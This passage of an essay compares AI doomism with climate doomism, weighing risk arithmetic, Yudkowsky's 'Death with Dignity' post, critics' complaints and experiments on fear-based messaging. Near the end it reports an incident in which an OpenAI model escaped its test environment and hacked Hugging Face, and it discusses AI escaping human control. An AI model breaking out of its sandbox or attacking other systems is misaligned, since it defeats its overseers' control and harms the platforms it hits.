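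P(doom) is also the wrong number for deciding whether to act, because it is the p that drops out of the formula d × L > C. Suppose a pessimist thinks a treaty against superintelligence would cut the risk from 90% to 60%, while an optimist thinks it would cut the risk from 5% to 1%. Then d is 30 percentage points for the pessimist and 4 for the optimist, so the pessimist has seven and a half times as much reason to want the treaty, despite thinking everyone will probably die even if governments sign it.

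Soares, for example, told Wong that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. By Mann's argument, somebody this gloomy would stop acting, yet Soares runs an organization that campaigns for a treaty. These choices are consistent. A pension pays out only if the world survives, so the decision to save depends on p, while the decision to campaign depends on d. But Soares isn't a typical member of the public, and a listener who hears that he doesn't save, but not that he campaigns, might reasonably decide to spend their own savings.

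A harder objection is that governments may never sign the pessimist's treaty. If the only thing that could save us is politically impossible, a conditional warning starts to resemble an unconditional one. But a small chance of success can still be worth pursuing. If a campaign raises the treaty's chances by only 1 in 10,000, it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, which is an expected 240,000 lives out of the eight billion people alive. These numbers are invented, and this kind of arithmetic can be abused. When L is this large, almost any scheme passes the test if its supporters can imagine it helping slightly. Supporters also need to show that their scheme wouldn't make things worse, for instance by driving development into secret military projects.

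### Death with dignity

Yudkowsky has not always sounded so willing to fight. On April 1, 2022, he published a post on the forum LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He began by declaring that humanity won't solve alignment, the problem of making advanced AI reliably do what people want. Since survival is unattainable, he wrote, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The date suggested a joke, but when an imaginary questioner in the post asks whether it is one, the answer is evasive.

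The opening is thoroughly doomist, but the rest of the post tells people to keep working. Yudkowsky defines dignity by the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom, and each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is worth about one bit, and so is raising it from 50% to 67%. By this measure, people can make progress even when they expect to lose.

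Yudkowsky had another reason for this measure. People who think only a miracle can save them are tempted to bet on one, and to excuse reckless or even violent plans by arguing that everyone will die otherwise. He wanted them to ask what would improve the odds in the world they believe they live in. Someone who assumes one lucky break tends to assume another, and soon ends up planning for a world that doesn't exist.

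Comparing his measure with d shows what it adds and what it hides:

| Change in the chance of doom | d | Dignity gained |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 30 points | 2.6 bits |
| 5% to 1% | 4 points | 2.4 bits |
| 50% to 33% | 17 points | 1 bit |
| 99% to 98% | 1 point | 1 bit |

The pessimist's treaty and the optimist's earn almost the same dignity, though the first prevents far more expected deaths. Measuring in bits makes effort look equally worthwhile whatever the starting odds, which helps morale but misleads about results. If a year's work gains one bit wherever it starts, it lowers the risk by 17 percentage points at even odds but by only 1 point when doom is 99% likely. Extreme pessimism therefore does reduce the benefit of acting, but so does extreme optimism, and 1 point of extinction risk is still an expected 80 million lives.

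Readers objected that the post was demoralizing. Within days Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on computer security and AI risk, answered with "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs". In card games, a losing player who plays to their outs works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish's advice does not assume better odds than Yudkowsky's, but it directs people to try to win.

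I think Ladish's slogan is better, though Yudkowsky had a point about people who plan around miracles. Mann's criticism fits "Death with Dignity" better than it fits the 2025 book. The post's opening calls survival unattainable, and readers have to follow an argument about logarithms to find out why they should keep working. The book pairs its grim prediction with something governments can do.

### False alarm, distraction and hype

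Critics of AI doom have other complaints that are easy to confuse with Mann's. The simplest is that the danger isn't real. Worrall (2026) objects in *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* that hacking a weak computer system "does not equal global doomsday". The article appeared on Watts Up With That, a website known for rejecting mainstream climate science. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* complains that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists now lists AI beside climate change and nuclear war as an existential threat. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* suggests that prophets of AI doom appeared just as the market for "climate alarmism" collapsed.

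If these critics are right that the danger isn't real, there is no reason to try to prevent it. But the comparison with climate is a poor reason to believe them. Having warned about climate change discredits someone only if those warnings were false, and the planet has kept warming. In Mann's scheme, critics who deny the danger are closer to the climate deniers than to him.

Another complaint is that AI doom takes attention from something more urgent. Prideaux (2026), in *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, describes a gathering where most people had forgotten the floods in Nepal while a few friends huddled excitedly over a meme giving AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. She wants people to notice the climate disasters already happening. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, makes the more familiar complaint that the neglected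 harms are AI's own. Neither version requires anyone to lose hope, since a person could respond to the warnings with great energy and still be working on the wrong problem.

The most cynical complaint is that the industry scares people to sell its products. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry announces that it will kill us all. The critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes the products look more capable than they are. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the latest round of warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

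Hype may explain some of what executives say, but it is a poor explanation for the warnings of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to ban the product, or of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (Duncan, 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*). Benthall links to a post by the computer scientist Cal Newport titled "Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay." The title raises a more awkward problem, because staff who sincerely believe the warning have to explain why they are still building the technology.

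### Where the analogy breaks

Because warming comes in degrees, Mann can truthfully tell people that it is never too late to prevent some of the damage. Extinction is all or nothing, and an AI could in principle escape human control for good, at which point the fatalists would be right. Until then, the closest equivalent to preventing a fraction of a degree of warming is lowering the probability of disaster a little. It is harder to rally people around that goal, because nobody can see a percentage point of risk disappear and experts disagree about how large the risk was to begin with.

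This disagreement also makes exaggeration harder to identify. Mann can point to a large body of research that contradicts Guy McPherson's forecast. There is no comparable body of research on AI, so somebody who calls a 90% estimate alarmist is usually only comparing it with their own. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, says that climate scientists spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers, and doubts that AI safety advocates will have the time to do the same.

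The AI problem looks easier in one respect: billions of people emit greenhouse gases, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI and perhaps one or two dozen governments matter. An agreement among them could have a large d, at least until more developers catch up. But the cost of restraint, C, may also be larger. The campaigner points out that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, and a halt to AI would delay whatever good it could do.

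Another difference is that oil companies spent decades playing down the danger of their product, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a public warning about the danger of theirs. Wong calls such alarm "perversely excellent marketing". AI companies could still benefit from one kind of fatalism, the belief that nobody can stop the technology because if one company or country holds back, a rival will build it anyway. The campaigner suspects that talk of an arms race with China may be "a convenient line" for American labs that would rather avoid strict rules at home. Even people who expect AI to be wonderful can believe in that race, and the belief gives them a reason not to bother with restraint.

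## What experiments and events show about dire messages

Mann's argument depends on the claim that people who think catastrophe is inevitable stop acting. To test this directly, researchers would tell one group that it is too late and another that catastrophe will come unless somebody acts, then see which group does more. They have mostly tested the broader category of fear appeals, which are messages meant to persuade people by frightening them. A fear appeal could leave its audience hopeless or determined, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

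The largest climate experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" account of what climate change will do, intended to provoke negative emotions. A control group read a passage of literature instead. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, a tedious task that funded one real tree for each page they finished.

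| Outcome | Effect of the doom-and-gloom message | Best result from any message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No clear effect | Up 2.3%, from making climate change feel closer |
| Support for climate policy | No clear effect overall, but a fall among sceptics | Up 2.6%, from writing a letter to a child to read in the future |
| Willingness to share | Up 12.1% | The doom-and-gloom message |
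| Trees planted | Down | No message beat the control group |

### Belief and sharing

The gloomy message made participants, even climate sceptics, more willing to share the fact. This could help a campaign or spread despair, but the experiment did not measure the effect on people who read the posts. The message had little room to raise belief in climate change, because the average participant already rated their belief at about 86 out of 100.

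Opinions about AI are less settled. An early experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation, which borrowed questions from 2023 polls, assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article dwelt on the dangers, another on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers calling the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. But readers also found that article less credible, which limited its effect. Mann says advocates who exaggerate lose credibility in the same way. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more inclined to read about AI risk and discuss it. The student urged caution about the results because she had tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. The experiment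 also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026, and 89 audience members answered the same questions before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the mean estimate of the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity rose by about 6 percentage points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from broad bands, so the median could only jump from one band to another. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

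The survey had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. The two investigators were also the speaker and the moderator, so some people may have answered to please them. Respondents had to answer the question on the assumption that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so the answers don't show whether they thought anyone could prevent the disaster. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, and I'd expect people who had given up to answer differently. But the survey had no question about whether they intended to act on it.

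Warnings of extinction also don't seem to make the public worry less about AI's present harms, contrary to the distraction complaint. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses did not consistently fall, and people still rated those harms as likelier. In the second experiment, the existential headlines appeared to reduce how much people thought the immediate harms would matter, but the effect disappeared in the third. The experiments are fairly good evidence about the public's worry but much weaker evidence about legislators, who have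 limited time and could neglect one problem for another without worrying about it any less.

Alarm might make action look pointless if it exaggerates how fast a threat is approaching. *UC Merced's People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment from March 2024 in which Menon and Zhang told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read earlier dates were not significantly more alarmed than those who read later ones. The closer deadline seems to have neither frightened nor paralysed people, although losing a job is a much milder prospect than extinction.

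### Policy support

The doom-and-gloom message did reduce support for climate policy among people who doubted climate change, and among some who were merely unsure. Mann could cite this as a case of alarm backfiring, but the cause was probably distrust rather than despair. A sceptic who thinks the problem is imaginary is more likely to suspect that somebody is trying to manipulate him than to decide that it's too late to solve it. In the formula d × L > C, he has lowered L, the loss he expects, rather than d. The result therefore supports Mann's warning about losing credibility with moderates better than it supports his argument about doomism.

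In another experiment, which came closer to testing fatalism, researchers asked 1,760 Americans about the climate provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that funded clean energy. Some first read a paragraph about warming that may soon exceed our ability to adapt and a mass extinction already under way. Independents who read it supported the law less. The researchers called the paragraph fatalistic, but although it was bleak, it didn't describe the climate as beyond saving. It also came just before a description of a law that would cut emissions, so readers may have concluded that the law was too small for the problem.

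In the Oxford experiment, all three AI articles raised support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant difference between them. Support was highest on average among readers of the hopeful article, partly because they thought regulation would work. This effect of perceived efficacy is the best evidence from the AI debate for Mann's advice to pair urgency with agency. But people who felt more afraid also supported regulation more, so fear was not reducing support.

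By contrast, the frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. This makes sense if the hopeful people had just read that others were already dealing with the danger. Hope that a problem can be solved is useful to a campaign, but it may not be if it comes from thinking that others are already solving the problem.

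### Effort

Answering a survey takes almost no effort, so the tree-planting result looks like Mann's best evidence. Members of the research team agreed, concluding in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action* that Mann and Ritchie were right to think that gloom can demoralize people into inaction.

I think they conclude too much. Writing a letter to a child and reading an appeal to work together also reduced tree planting, and neither is especially gloomy. The exercises that reduced it also took the longest, so people may simply have wanted to finish the survey. Some of the reductions remained when Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, so impatience may not explain everything. They list helplessness as one of several possible causes.

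The task is also an odd measure of activism, which is what Mann worries about losing. A person could decide that a few trees won't make much difference to the climate, close the browser and go to a march.

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, measured actions closer to those Mann has in mind. They tested 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 Americans, who could then sign petitions, write to their representatives, donate money or commit to attending climate marches. The researchers delivered the letters and the donations were real, but several of the other actions were only promises.

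The most consistently effective approach was to tell people about campaigns that had worked, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for the Inflation Reduction Act, and add that taking part would make them happier. This raised public advocacy by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. In follow-up tests, neither the evidence of success nor the promise of happiness worked as well alone. A message that paired frightening predictions with solutions was less effective. Mann recommends roughly that pairing of urgency and agency, so the result suggests he may be right about agency but overestimate how well fear works.

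A message that does less well than the winner has not necessarily backfired. Another of the top performers was fairly bleak. It described America's natural treasures as sacred and increasingly polluted, and urged people to fight "before it is too late". This message raised financial advocacy by 6 points, had the largest effect on actual donations, and worked on Republicans, whom most of the messages barely moved. Its warning was conditional, and none of the 17 messages told people that it was already too late. The researchers could not tell how long any of the effects lasted, because only a quarter of participants answered a follow-up two weeks later.

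Mann co-wrote the study that comes closest to testing a conditional warning. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, assigned 7,624 Americans to one of 17 exercises or a control group. Some people imagined living in a bad future that could result if climate change is not addressed, while others imagined a good future that climate action could bring. Imagining the bad future raised people's intentions to act more than any other exercise did, but imagining the good one did not significantly raise them.

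The bad future made people more afraid and angrier, but it didn't make them think their actions would have more impact. Information about carbon footprints did the reverse, raising the perceived impact of actions without making people more inclined to take them. So a lack of perceived efficacy isn't always what keeps people from acting. Perhaps people who already assume a disaster is preventable need a lesson in what works less than they need a reason to care. Doomism would still be harmful, because it undermines their belief that the disaster can be prevented.

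The study measured intentions, which people often fail to carry out, and its lessons apply mainly to people who accept that the climate is changing. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) defend this focus in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, arguing that mobilizing believers may work better than trying to convert the minority who deny the problem. Mann fears losing these same believers to despair.

Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* reports a 2025 survey of 1,431 Canadians in which only 11–12% thought climate action no longer mattered. Respondents guessed that 42% of Canadians held this view. About 18% remembered David Suzuki's declaration that it was too late. They often felt frustrated, helpless or anxious, and just over half had discussed the declaration with people around them. Mann predicts such helplessness, but many of these people were also talking about the climate, and the survey does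 not show whether they did more or less about it afterwards.

Overestimating how many people have given up may matter more than Suzuki did. Somebody who thinks four in ten of their neighbours have given up has less reason to expect a campaign to succeed. Writers who complain that doomism is everywhere could be encouraging that mistake. Ross calls for research on whether doom affects action. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) have registered a US experiment, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, on beliefs about the long-term future and climate change. It is due to end in January 2027.

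### Low appeal is not demoralization

People who want AI campaigners to stop talking about extinction often cite a message test by the Seismic Foundation, a group that studies how to mobilize the public on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Jobs ranked first and children second, while existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

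This method is good at finding out which message people prefer, because nobody can call everything important. But some theme has to come last even if all six make people act. Here are two invented sets of results for a petition:

| Message | Signatures per 100 people, case A | Signatures per 100 people, case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Jobs | 12 | 12 |
| Extinction | 8 | 1 |

The extinction message more than doubles the number of signatures in case A but demoralizes people in case B. If preferences follow the signatures, the extinction message ranks below the jobs message in both cases, so the ranking can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them would have required a group that saw no message and something for everyone to do afterwards.

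Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". The ranking supports narrower advice, that a campaign with room for one slogan should probably choose jobs or children. Even that is uncertain, because each theme had only three messages and one bad slogan can pull down the average, as happened to mental health. A compelling theme also may not bring people to a protest. The researchers found in focus groups that people who worry about their jobs rarely connect the worry to politics, and tend to think it's up to them to retrain.

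They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and therefore dismiss talk of extinction. If so, the audience is rejecting the warning rather than believing it and losing hope. Campaigners would need to make the danger more believable to people who reject the warning, and the solution more believable to people who have lost hope.

*Engagious' Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests (2026)* describes two rounds of focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. In each round, groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the executives with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment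 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds and gives no participant numbers, so this finding is only suggestive. But the horror didn't put people off regulation. The script went on to propose specific remedies, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reporting, and people in both camps were receptive. Their doubts were mostly about whether the remedies would work. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules, and some conservative men worried that China wouldn't follow them, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. In the first round, people had backed the policies whether or not they feared a future catastrophe, so campaigners may be able to win support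 for such policies without convincing anyone of doom.

None of these AI studies compares the message "it is too late" with "it will happen unless we act". The Oxford articles varied in fear and hope, the Seismic test varied the subject, and the Harvard and Engagious audiences heard warnings paired with actions they could take. This research therefore does not establish that AI doomers are demoralizing the public.

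### Polls, protests and elections

Polls show that Americans who expect an unwelcome technology don't always resign themselves to it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, a majority expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. But people who expect superhuman AI don't necessarily expect it to kill them, and it takes no effort to tell a pollster that you want a pause.

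AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters that June, found 86% in favour of a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute is an advocacy group, and its results varied with the wording of the questions. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the alternative offered. Three-quarters of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't mean they would take part themselves. When the Seismic Foundation asked people in five countries to rank problems in 2025, AI came below war, climate change and unemployment. People can broadly support AI safeguards while giving AI low priority, and neither finding shows whether warnings of doom helped.

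Protests are better evidence of effort, but they leave out the people Mann is worried about. The school strikes and Extinction Rebellion grew up around frightening messages, which shows that such messages don't paralyse everyone. Anyone the messages did paralyse would have stayed at home uncounted, so a grim speech could discourage more people than it mobilised without anyone noticing.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 can't settle the matter either. Candidates who talked about AI may have won because of electricity prices or an unpopular president, and there was no comparison group of voters who went through the same campaign without hearing about doom. The Hugging Face break-in also happened only months before the vote, so voters who had become more worried about AI may have been reacting to what it had done rather than to predictions.
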